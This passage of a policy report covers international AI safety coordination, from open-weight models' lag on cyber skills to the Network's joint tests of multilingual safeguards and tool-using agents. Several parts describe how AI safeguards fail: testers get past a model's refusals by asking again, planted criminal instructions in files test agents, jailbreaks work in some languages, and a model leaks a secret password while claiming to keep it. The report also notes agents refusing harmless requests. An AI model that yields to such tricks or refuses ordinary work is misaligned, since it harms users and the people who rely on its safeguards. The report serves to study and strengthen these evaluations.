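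| Human autonomy | National for most measures | Schools and health services can set their own rules | Summed effort: studies from many countries add to the evidence |

The last two risks are no less serious than the others. A government may lose more from unemployment than from cyberattacks and still have little need for a treaty on unemployment.

A risk that fits two types may need different partners for each. For example, a single well-funded laboratory can repair a flaw in common software, but the repair protects only the organisations that install it. The number of countries involved also varies among weakest-link measures. A country without an advanced developer can't be the weakest link in the release of dangerous models, but it can be in the sale of laboratory materials.

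### An example with ten countries

In a hypothetical example, ten countries require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous materials, as some suppliers of synthetic DNA already do. Nine of the countries stop between 90 and 98 percent of dangerous orders, and the tenth stops 30 percent. On average, 12 dangerous orders in 100 get through, but an attacker who knows the rates will order from the tenth country, where 70 in 100 get through.

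If the first nine countries made their screening perfect, the average would rise to 93 percent, but the attacker's chance of success would stay at 70 percent. If instead the tenth country improved from 30 to 90 percent, the average would rise to 94 percent and the attacker's chance of success would fall to 10 percent. Spending more on the tenth country alone would then not reduce that chance further, because another country also stops only 90 percent.

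The nine careful countries would therefore do better to pay for the tenth country's screening than to perfect their own. Barrett similarly argues that failed states can be the weak links in an effort that needs every country.

The example assumes that the attacker knows which country is laxest and can receive goods from it. If attackers chose countries at random, the average across countries would be the right measure. The example also assumes a single attempt. If an attacker could keep trying after a refusal, and each attempt were independent, ten attempts against 90 percent screening would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). So the countries would also need to tell each other about the orders they refuse.

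### How far open-weight models lag behind

The least protected AI model available is usually an open-weight one. According to the Report, open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more exact estimate of this gap for cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed American models.

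The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model that was seven months older, so the headline estimate of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, not DeepSeek V4-Pro. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

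Neither safeguards nor price would have stopped an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The estimate covers only cyber skills, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The lag may also not stay this short. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If the same lag applied to them, open-weight equivalents would appear between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results do not predict this. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The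 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That gap in scores cannot be converted directly into months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other organisations' data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so it seems reasonable to plan for a lag of well under a year.

Suppose the United States alone requires developers to monitor how customers use their models and to block attackers' accounts. While only American closed models have a given ability, this rule protects people everywhere. About four to seven months later, if the lag holds, an attacker can download a model that has the same ability but isn't covered by the rule. The rule still keeps attackers away from newer and stronger models, but it no longer keeps them from getting that ability.

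How much those months help depends on how quickly defenders can fix their systems. Five months' notice helps a software company that repairs flaws within weeks much more than a water utility that replaces its control systems every fifteen years. A Chinese rule alone wouldn't close the gap, because American companies also publish open-weight models.

An agreement on open-weight releases would need to include only the few countries whose developers are near the frontier. Barrett argues that inequalities between countries make public goods easier to supply, and this may be such a case. But agreement would be difficult because these countries are rivals, and each has commercial reasons to want its models used around the world.

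### What rivals can safely share

Rival countries can cooperate on technical work. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, jointly researched ways to verify nuclear tests during the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of joint AI safety work carry the least risk for the countries involved. Bengio is one of its 22 authors.

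Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of cooperation for four dangers. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. It might help a rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge. Partners might learn other sensitive information, such as weak points in the electricity grid. They might also use their access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

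| Area | Main dangers | Parts that are easier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems; a partner may build in a way to fake compliance | Checks limited to claims that both sides already know; openly published code with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and a common definition of an incident | States and companies may bend standards to their own advantage | Rules that write down what all sides already know |
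| Infrastructure, such as shared computing power | Partners may use it to build more capable or harmful systems, or tamper with it | General software for running tests, such as the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do | Methods that draw out a model's best performance can also improve it; tests of cyber skills may reveal secrets | Tests for false or biased content; research on whether tests are reliable |

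They conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, though they do not advise against the other two. Their reasoning is qualitative, and they leave the benefits of each area for later research. Cooperation in a low-risk area could therefore achieve little. This is most likely with protocols, because governments can agree on a text that doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

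The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, reaches a similar conclusion. It came out of a meeting in Singapore that May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes "areas of mutual interest" as research and information that competitors can share with very little risk to themselves, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. These areas include some verification methods, risk management standards, risk evaluations and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, but exclude sensitive intellectual property. The Consensus also treats managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

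This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues on this point and both Bengio and Bucknall contributed to it. The Consensus is also more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues are. The two positions are compatible if governments share thresholds and general methods but keep the most sensitive test questions to themselves. Still, the support of researchers at Chinese and American companies suggests that some areas are acceptable to both sides, although it commits neither government.

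### Whether cooperation helps the wrong side

Opponents of cooperation on AI safety fear that it will help a rival catch up. Some safety work has made models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improved both safety and performance. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" brought out better answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work, so a country can't share those measures without sharing part of the capability. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment work, which aims to make AI behave as intended, is also commercially valuable. It advises governments to support specifically the part that reduces accidents or misuse.

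The danger of sharing information with a rival depends on what a country shares. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither set off a weapon by mistake, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Sharing a definition of an AI incident is at least as harmless. Bucknall and colleagues also report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, so much of the relevant knowledge is already public. The danger remains for secret tests of cyber or biological abilities, where a leak could be serious and the rival has no other easy source.

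Another fear is that cooperation will slow down whichever side is more careful. Shared research takes little beyond staff time, but limits on frontier development could set that side back much more. If American developers paused for six months and Chinese developers did not, the Americans could lose most or all of a lead like the one AISI measured.

Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that a limit starts only when named rivals have also accepted it, as the Montreal Protocol's sanctions started only once enough countries had signed. But each side would need to check that the other was complying, and according to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for verifying the use of computing hardware are still at an early stage. The objection is therefore much stronger against limits on development today than against common protocols, against which it is weak. It is also a good reason to start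 joint research on verification now, since neither side could trust a limit without that research, and doing it commits nobody to a limit.

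## Dividing the work between countries

Governments that agree to act together on a risk still have to decide who does what. Testing one advanced model for cyber skills, biological knowledge and behaviour in dozens of languages takes more specialists than most governments employ. If each country works alone, several will probably repeat the same easy tests and leave the difficult ones undone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest giving each participant duties that match its actual control over models, its access to information and its ability to respond. Their proposal is about governments, companies and researchers, but the principle also works between countries.

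### What each country can contribute

The United Kingdom's main advantage is technical expertise. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, tests leading models before their release, and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Some of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the United States, CAISI also tests models, and in February 2026 it announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. Canada has a smaller institute that works largely through existing research bodies. Governments could easily lose their experts to developers, who can pay more.

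Legal power over developers lies mostly outside Britain. The British institute can obtain a model only with the company's consent. The United States has authority over most leading developers, but CAISI relies mainly on voluntary agreements with them. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, but since August 2025 its AI Act has imposed duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market. China has authority over DeepSeek and Alibaba, and it has rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content and chatbots that imitate people. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026.

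Britain and the EU could help each other. The EU can demand access to a model, and British testers may know better what to look for in it. But the British institute could pass on its results only if its agreement with the developer allowed this, and the EU could use them only if they would survive a challenge in court. The EU also has no power over a model that a company decides not to offer in Europe.

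Some countries matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that only a few economies can build the most advanced chips and data centres. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea makes much of the memory, Japan supplies essential materials and equipment, and China refines many of the minerals. Together these countries could record where advanced chips go, which would help everyone work out who can train a frontier model.

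So far they have used this position mainly to compete, through export controls. The World Bank notes that the signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, have strong defence and trade ties with the United States. China would probably see any safety role for that group as an attempt to hold it back.

Knowledge of languages and local conditions is more widely spread. A speaker at a United Nations meeting pointed out that the world has more than 7,000 languages and that AI training and evaluation cover only a fraction of them. Singapore has a test environment for generative AI and works on the languages of South East Asia. India set up its safety institute as a network of universities and other partners, which suits a country with 22 official languages. Kenya belongs to the Network and can contribute Swahili to its joint tests. A tester in Nairobi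 also knows how a mobile-money fraud usually begins, which is knowledge that more computing power in London would not replace.

Finally, countries can divide the work according to the diplomatic roles they already have. While chairing the G7 in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD now collects companies' reports under the code. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the OECD's Secretary-General said in February 2026 that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports. France hosted the 2025 summit in Paris, where China signed a declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi.

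China is building a role as an organiser for developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. ECNS's *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece from a Chinese state news service, describes the organisation's work as coordinating global rules and helping developing countries build capacity. China and the United States can each bring together governments that the other can't, since a convenor needs other countries' acceptance more than it needs expertise.

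### How unequal the capacity is

Many governments lack the staff for even one of these jobs. The most detailed recent evidence is an assessment of 24 countries by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. It covers six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and then 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Each country gets one of five grades on each indicator, from S at the top to D. An A for safety research, for instance, requires a national research body, a public report since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count grades S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Their information about laws and institutions runs to 31 August 2026.

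| Dimension | Share of grades that are S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
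| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Permissions and responsibility for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

These governments are better prepared to write standards and attend meetings than to deal with an incident. Only a quarter of them have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so a plan that relies on reports from every country would start without most of them. High-income countries did better overall, while upper-middle-income countries and the poorer group had similar results.

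The method has several weaknesses. It records whether public documents show that an arrangement exists, not how well it works, so an institute with five researchers can get the same grade as one with a hundred. Work that a government keeps secret doesn't count. Rules count only if they mention AI, so a country with a strict rule that all serious cyberattacks must be reported may get no credit for it. EU law is counted separately for France, Germany and Italy, although it is one set of rules.

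The sample also has only three countries below the upper-middle-income level (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), which is too few to say much about poor countries. Zeng Yi heads an institute in Beijing, which could bias the assessment of China. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh reduce this risk by not ranking countries and by publishing their criteria, so anyone who doubts a grade can repeat the search.

The second Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries up to September 2025. According to its press release, Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, researchers found evidence that active policy frameworks were being carried out in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. Because the overall figure includes the Global South, the gap between richer and poorer countries must be wider than ten points. The index is mostly about human rights,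 so it is better evidence of countries' general ability to put AI policy into practice than of how they handle frontier risks.

Money explains part of the difference. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's latest spending review set aside £240 million for the institute, enough for just over three and a half years at that rate. Canada started its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual funding. Even the British sum is small compared with what frontier developers spend, but few developing countries could justify spending that much while their hospitals lack doctors.

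The most quoted figure on unequal capacity compares the number of cybersecurity incident response teams, which detect attacks and help victims recover, in rich and poor countries. Before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in 2026, the UN envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries had 500 such teams and low-income countries only six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. He cited the *World Development Report 2026*, which counts more than 500 teams in high-income countries. Its figure of six is the number of low-income countries, not teams, and includes only countries with a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association.

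One number therefore counts teams and the other counts countries, so a rich country can add dozens to its total while a poor country adds only one, however many teams it has. FIRST also charges a membership fee, so a poor country may have a working team that is missing from the count. The figure is some years old, because the World Bank took it from *Digital First Responders* (2024), which de Salins, Collett and colleagues wrote in partnership with FIRST.

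On this count, about three-quarters of the roughly 25 low-income countries have no team in the association through which such teams exchange warnings. Even Costa Rica, which is far richer than any of them, declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022. A government that can't respond to ordinary cyberattacks is unlikely to have spare staff for AI incidents.

### An example with two institutes

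Economists' theory of comparative advantage shows why a weak institute can still help a strong one. Suppose institute A needs 100 hours to evaluate a model's cyber skills and 200 hours to test its safety in several languages, while institute B needs 500 hours and 250 hours. A is faster at both. But B could do two language evaluations in the time it needs for one cyber evaluation. A could do only half a language evaluation in the time it needs for a cyber one. B should therefore do language evaluations.

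Each institute has 3,000 hours a year, and a model counts as tested once it has had both a cyber and a language evaluation. Working alone, A can test ten models and B can test four. If they don't talk to each other, B's four may all be among A's ten, in which case only ten models are tested. If they split the list, they can test 14. If B does only language evaluations, it can complete 12, and A has time for 18 cyber evaluations and the remaining six language evaluations. Together they then test 18 models with the same staff.

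This assumes that each institute completely trusts the other's results. If they want some protection against mistakes, both institutes can separately run both evaluations on a few models.

| Arrangement | Models tested | Models that both institutes test in full |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination, with B's models all among A's | 10 | 4 |
| Splitting the list of models | 14 | 0 |
| Specialising | 18 | 0 |
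| Specialising, with one model repeated | 16 | 1 |
| Specialising, with two models repeated | 14 | 2 |
| Specialising, with four models repeated | 10 | 4 |

Each repeated model reduces the total by two. After two repetitions, the institutes test no more models than they would by splitting the list, although they have a check on their work. After four, the total is back to its starting level. Repetition reduces the total this much mainly because B is so slow at cyber evaluations.

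B could save time by reviewing the records of A's cyber evaluations instead of repeating them. If each review took 50 hours, B could check 15 evaluations in the 750 hours it needs to repeat one in full. Coverage would be 16 models either way. A review would find errors in how A ran its test or read the results, but it probably wouldn't reveal that A had designed the wrong test, so a sensible plan would include many reviews and an occasional full repetition.

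The numbers are invented, and real institutes can't move staff between subjects so easily. The calculation also leaves out learning. If B never evaluates cyber skills, it will still need at least 500 hours five years from now. A country that eventually wants its own experts may reasonably accept some lost efficiency now.

### How specialisation fails

In the example, A runs all the cyber evaluations. If hackers break into its systems, or a developer withdraws its access, everyone loses this information at once. The usual remedy is to name a deputy for each task and give it enough of the work to stay competent. One evaluation a year would hardly be enough, so a deputy takes more resources than it first appears. Governments could limit this burden by appointing deputies only for the tests they would need in an emergency.

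The deputy also helps because partners may be unable to check what the specialist tells them. The AI Security Institute publishes many of its tools, including the testing software Inspect, but another institute also needs the questions, the settings and access to the model to repeat a result. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose that evaluators explain the scope of their conclusions, the uncertainties and any conflicts of interest. They also propose that countries start by exchanging methods and testing jointly, and only gradually explore mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's results. This order seems right, since a government that hasn't seen how a partner works has little reason to rely on that partner's results.

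Some findings are too dangerous or too sensitive to share. A full report on how a model helped to attack a power grid would be useful to attackers, and a developer may have let testers use its model only if they kept the details confidential. Links with intelligence agencies make sharing harder. The interim director of the British institute was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Such experience is valuable for cyber testing, but countries outside Britain's intelligence partnerships are unlikely to see the most sensitive results.

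Governments could share the results of testing a model's capabilities at several levels of detail. All partners would learn whether the model had crossed an agreed capability threshold, and a smaller group would also see the test method. Partners told only the verdict would have to trust it, but an expert from another country, with a security clearance and the developer's agreement, could read the full results and confirm the verdict without revealing them.

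A country that specialises in one task can also drop it, sometimes because of an election. When the British institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, any partner that had relied on it for bias tests would have had to start again. The United States reorganised its institute as CAISI that June. Funding over several years, such as Britain's, protects an institute's size but doesn't stop its subject from changing. An agreement could also require a country to give a year's notice before it gives up a task, and to hand over its tests and data. A new government could still break the agreement, but the partners would lose less if they already had copies of the tests.

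Poorer countries worry that they'll do work for others without any say in it. They might translate questions and label harmful answers while institutes in rich countries decide what to test. Gill has warned of a future in which low- and middle-income countries cannot help set standards and become "testing grounds" for AI systems, according to Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*. Their exclusion would continue an existing pattern. ECNS cites a UN figure that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

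One remedy is to limit the influence of the largest powers. GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* reports that the UN's scientific panel has 40 members, only two of them from the United States and two from China. But a seat on a panel that reviews evidence gives a country no control over a particular test. It would matter more to let the institute that provides the Swahili questions help decide what the test is for and which answers count as failures. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that poorer countries need tools they can maintain themselves, with long-term technical support. Otherwise they remain dependent on whoever wrote the software. A proposed capacity-building fund could pay for some of this.

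### Assigned roles and volunteers

Most roles so far have gone to whoever volunteered. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. According to the UK government, the project began with over £15 million and the support of Canada's safety institute, among others. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI later added £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, bringing the total to more than £27 million. Britain didn't need a treaty or permission to take the lead. Countries have also volunteered to lead joint tests within the Network.

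Letting volunteers choose their tasks is quick, and they usually care about the work. However, they choose the tasks they like, and those who pay can influence the agenda. OpenAI has an interest in which alignment problems receive money, so the project needs rules that keep funders from selecting grants. The assessment of 24 countries also gives some idea of what governments do when they choose freely. Sixteen have stable arrangements for standards and 14 for taking part in international bodies, but only seven have them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. Cost may explain some of the difference, and governments may also prefer meetings to emergency drills.

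Assigning roles would fill such gaps, but somebody needs the authority to assign them. The OECD does not include China, and the new organisation in Shanghai does not include the United States. The UN includes both but cannot order national institutes to act. Participants at the New Delhi summit discussed an international incident-response centre, according to Digital Watch. Such a centre would need a host, a budget and staff on call at night, and a general call for volunteers may not produce all three. Roles can also go to the wrong countries if governments assign them as diplomatic favours.

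The World Health Organization combines the two approaches in its work on influenza. Laboratories and their governments offer their services, and the organisation designates the laboratories as collaborating centres, normally for four years at a time. Several centres on different continents study the circulating viruses, so the choice of strains for each season's vaccine doesn't depend on a single laboratory or government.

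AI institutes could copy this without a new treaty. They would publish a list of tasks, invite offers, and appoint a lead and a deputy for each task for a fixed term. They would then need to negotiate only over the tasks nobody wanted. The other countries could pay whichever country took one on, for the same reason that it made sense for nine careful countries to pay for the tenth's screening. Incident reporting would probably be the first task to need such payments, since few countries are ready for it and most of the benefits go to other countries.

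## Testing models together

Dividing up the testing saves work only if institutes can use each other's results, but two competent teams can test the same model and get quite different scores. Most of the joint work on this problem has taken place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

### The Network and its change of name

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), traced its origin in its mission statement to a statement of intent from the Seoul summit that May. Participants at the launch wanted common testing methods partly to avoid a "patchwork" of national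 rules, as Swift reported in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* (2024).

China is not a member. The members can still test Chinese open-weight models, as AISI did when it compared their cyber skills with those of American models. But no Chinese institute helps design the joint tests, so the Chinese government has little reason to rely on the results.

The members removed "safety" from the Network's name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. American policy probably had more to do with this than the reasons given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which are long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Those reasons explain little, since the Network had worked on testing methods from the start. The United States had removed the same word from its own institute's name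 six months earlier, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence". With a leading member pursuing that last aim, the Network is unlikely to invite China.

The UK became the Network's coordinator at the same time, after the members had completed three joint testing exercises. Since then, they have turned the lessons from those exercises into guidance, with a consensus statement in February 2026 and a first best-practice document in July. Guidance can reach many more evaluators than a joint test, but it is harder to tell whether they follow it.

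### November 2024: one model and three sets of scores

The first exercise was a trial run in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and ability in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes mainly wanted to see whether their methods agreed.

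| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after correction (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Software scored the answers to both tests against a key, so differences in judgement can't explain the gaps. In mathematics, the teams exchanged code and read the model's full answers together. They found they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Correcting this raised Singapore's score by more than six points.

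The gap in reading comprehension arose because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American score is therefore better evidence of what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British score is better evidence of what it does for someone who just asks a question.

Only the American institute ran the language benchmark. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples it received were in English, which may have widened the gap.

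### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They first published it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that Singapore gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each language. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model judged the answers, then human reviewers did, and the humans' verdict counted when the two disagreed.

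On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. But in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

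The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge model decided that the model had kept the secret, even though the reply contained the password.

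Human reviewers also had difficulties. The Canadian institute assessed the Cantonese answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The Canadian copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe it was harmless. One model also answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. Most languages had only a few reviewers and the results come from a single run, so differences of a few points between languages may not be meaningful.

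### July 2025: agents that use tools

Nine of the ten members took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States as a participant, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, one closed and one open-weight, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This round added Hindi and removed Cantonese and Malay. The models acted as agents, with simulated tools for actions such as reading files and sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file that contained a criminal instruction, or to a batch of social media posts, one of which included a password. Human reviewers and two judge models assessed every step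 the agents took and the final answer.

The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The open-weight model passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The closed model did better in English than in the other languages, but the open-weight model did not. These rates are far below those of the language exercise, but a failure did not necessarily mean that the agent did harm. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. A single pass rate therefore does not separate dangerous behaviour from incompetence, and a more capable agent might fail less often but do more damage when it did.

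The judge models were less accurate at judging agents than conversations. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the reviewers. An institute therefore can't correct a judge model's scores by subtracting the same amount in every language.

The UK led the part on cyberattacks. British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models ten attempts at each task in two sets of hacking puzzles, one with 40 professional-level tasks and the other with 79 mostly easier ones. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped. Chance also mattered a good deal. In the easier set, one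 model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, according to the AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The model that did worse at higher temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, is Model F in the summary but Model E in the full report by Seah and colleagues. A partner that had only the summary might choose the wrong settings for its next test.

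### What to settle before a test

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the members' consensus that evaluators should decide on their purpose before they start and report enough for others to repeat the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes into more detail. Together with the three exercises, it shows what institutes need to agree on to get comparable results.

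The partners should first decide what claim they want the result to support. They need to measure a model's best performance to learn whether it could help a skilled attacker, and its performance in ordinary use to learn whether a hospital can use it. The Network recommends preregistration, in which the partners write down and approve the plan before collecting any data. This prevents them from choosing the question to fit the results.

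They then have to agree on the prompts. A prompt that one model understands may confuse another, so identical prompts may not give a fair comparison. The Network advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts based on the test's purpose. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on different questions from those they use for the final result. Otherwise they may find a prompt that suits those particular questions and overestimate the model. As a rule of thumb, they can look closely at two to five questions, use 70% to 80% of the set for adjustments, and keep the rest for the final result.

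The plan should also list the tools an agent may use, what it may do with them, and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. Internet access is particularly important to specify because some models look up the answers. The partners need to name the exact model version and the company that runs it for them, since some providers run a cheaper, worse-performing form of the same model.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, even at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness. The partners therefore have to agree on how many attempts to run and how to combine the results. They could report the average or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

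Governments testing a model together need written scoring criteria with examples of borderline cases. If a model acts as judge, people should check a representative sample of its verdicts. The language exercise suggests taking a separate sample in each language, because a judge model that works well in English may not work in Japanese.

Finally, the partners should report a margin of error and keep complete records of the model's inputs and outputs. Singapore's low score in mathematics would have been hard to explain without such records.

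This guidance covers automated tests of what models can do. It does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test agents and safeguards, which were the subjects of the Network's last two exercises. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention in the next guidance.

In February the members had listed five open questions: whether to base tests on a theory of how harm would occur, what to test first with limited resources, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test complete systems instead of models alone. Three institutes have since published papers giving their views. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold data that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. France's institute advises evaluators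 to start with quick tests and to ask which results would change a decision. Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments. These papers do not bind the other members, and the questions about theories of harm and report templates are still open.

### How one model gets two success rates

Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 tasks. The model solves 40 of them on every attempt and another 30 on one attempt in five. It never solves the remaining 30. Ten of the 40 easy tasks require a web browser.

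Institute A provides a browser, allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model has an 89% chance of solving each of the 30 uncertain tasks at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so A can expect a success rate of about 67%. Institute B provides no browser and allows one attempt. It can expect 30 successes on the easy tasks and six on the uncertain ones, for a success rate of 36%.

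| Tools | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| With a browser | 46% | 67% |
| Without a browser | 36% | 57% |

About 21 points of the gap between A and B come from the number of attempts and 10 from the browser. Margins of error would not show this, because they reflect only which tasks the institutes happened to choose, not how they ran the test. With 100 tasks, each institute would report a margin of about nine points either way, and a reader might conclude that the two had tested different models.

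Similar scores can also mislead. Three attempts without a browser would give about 45%, almost the same as one attempt with a browser.

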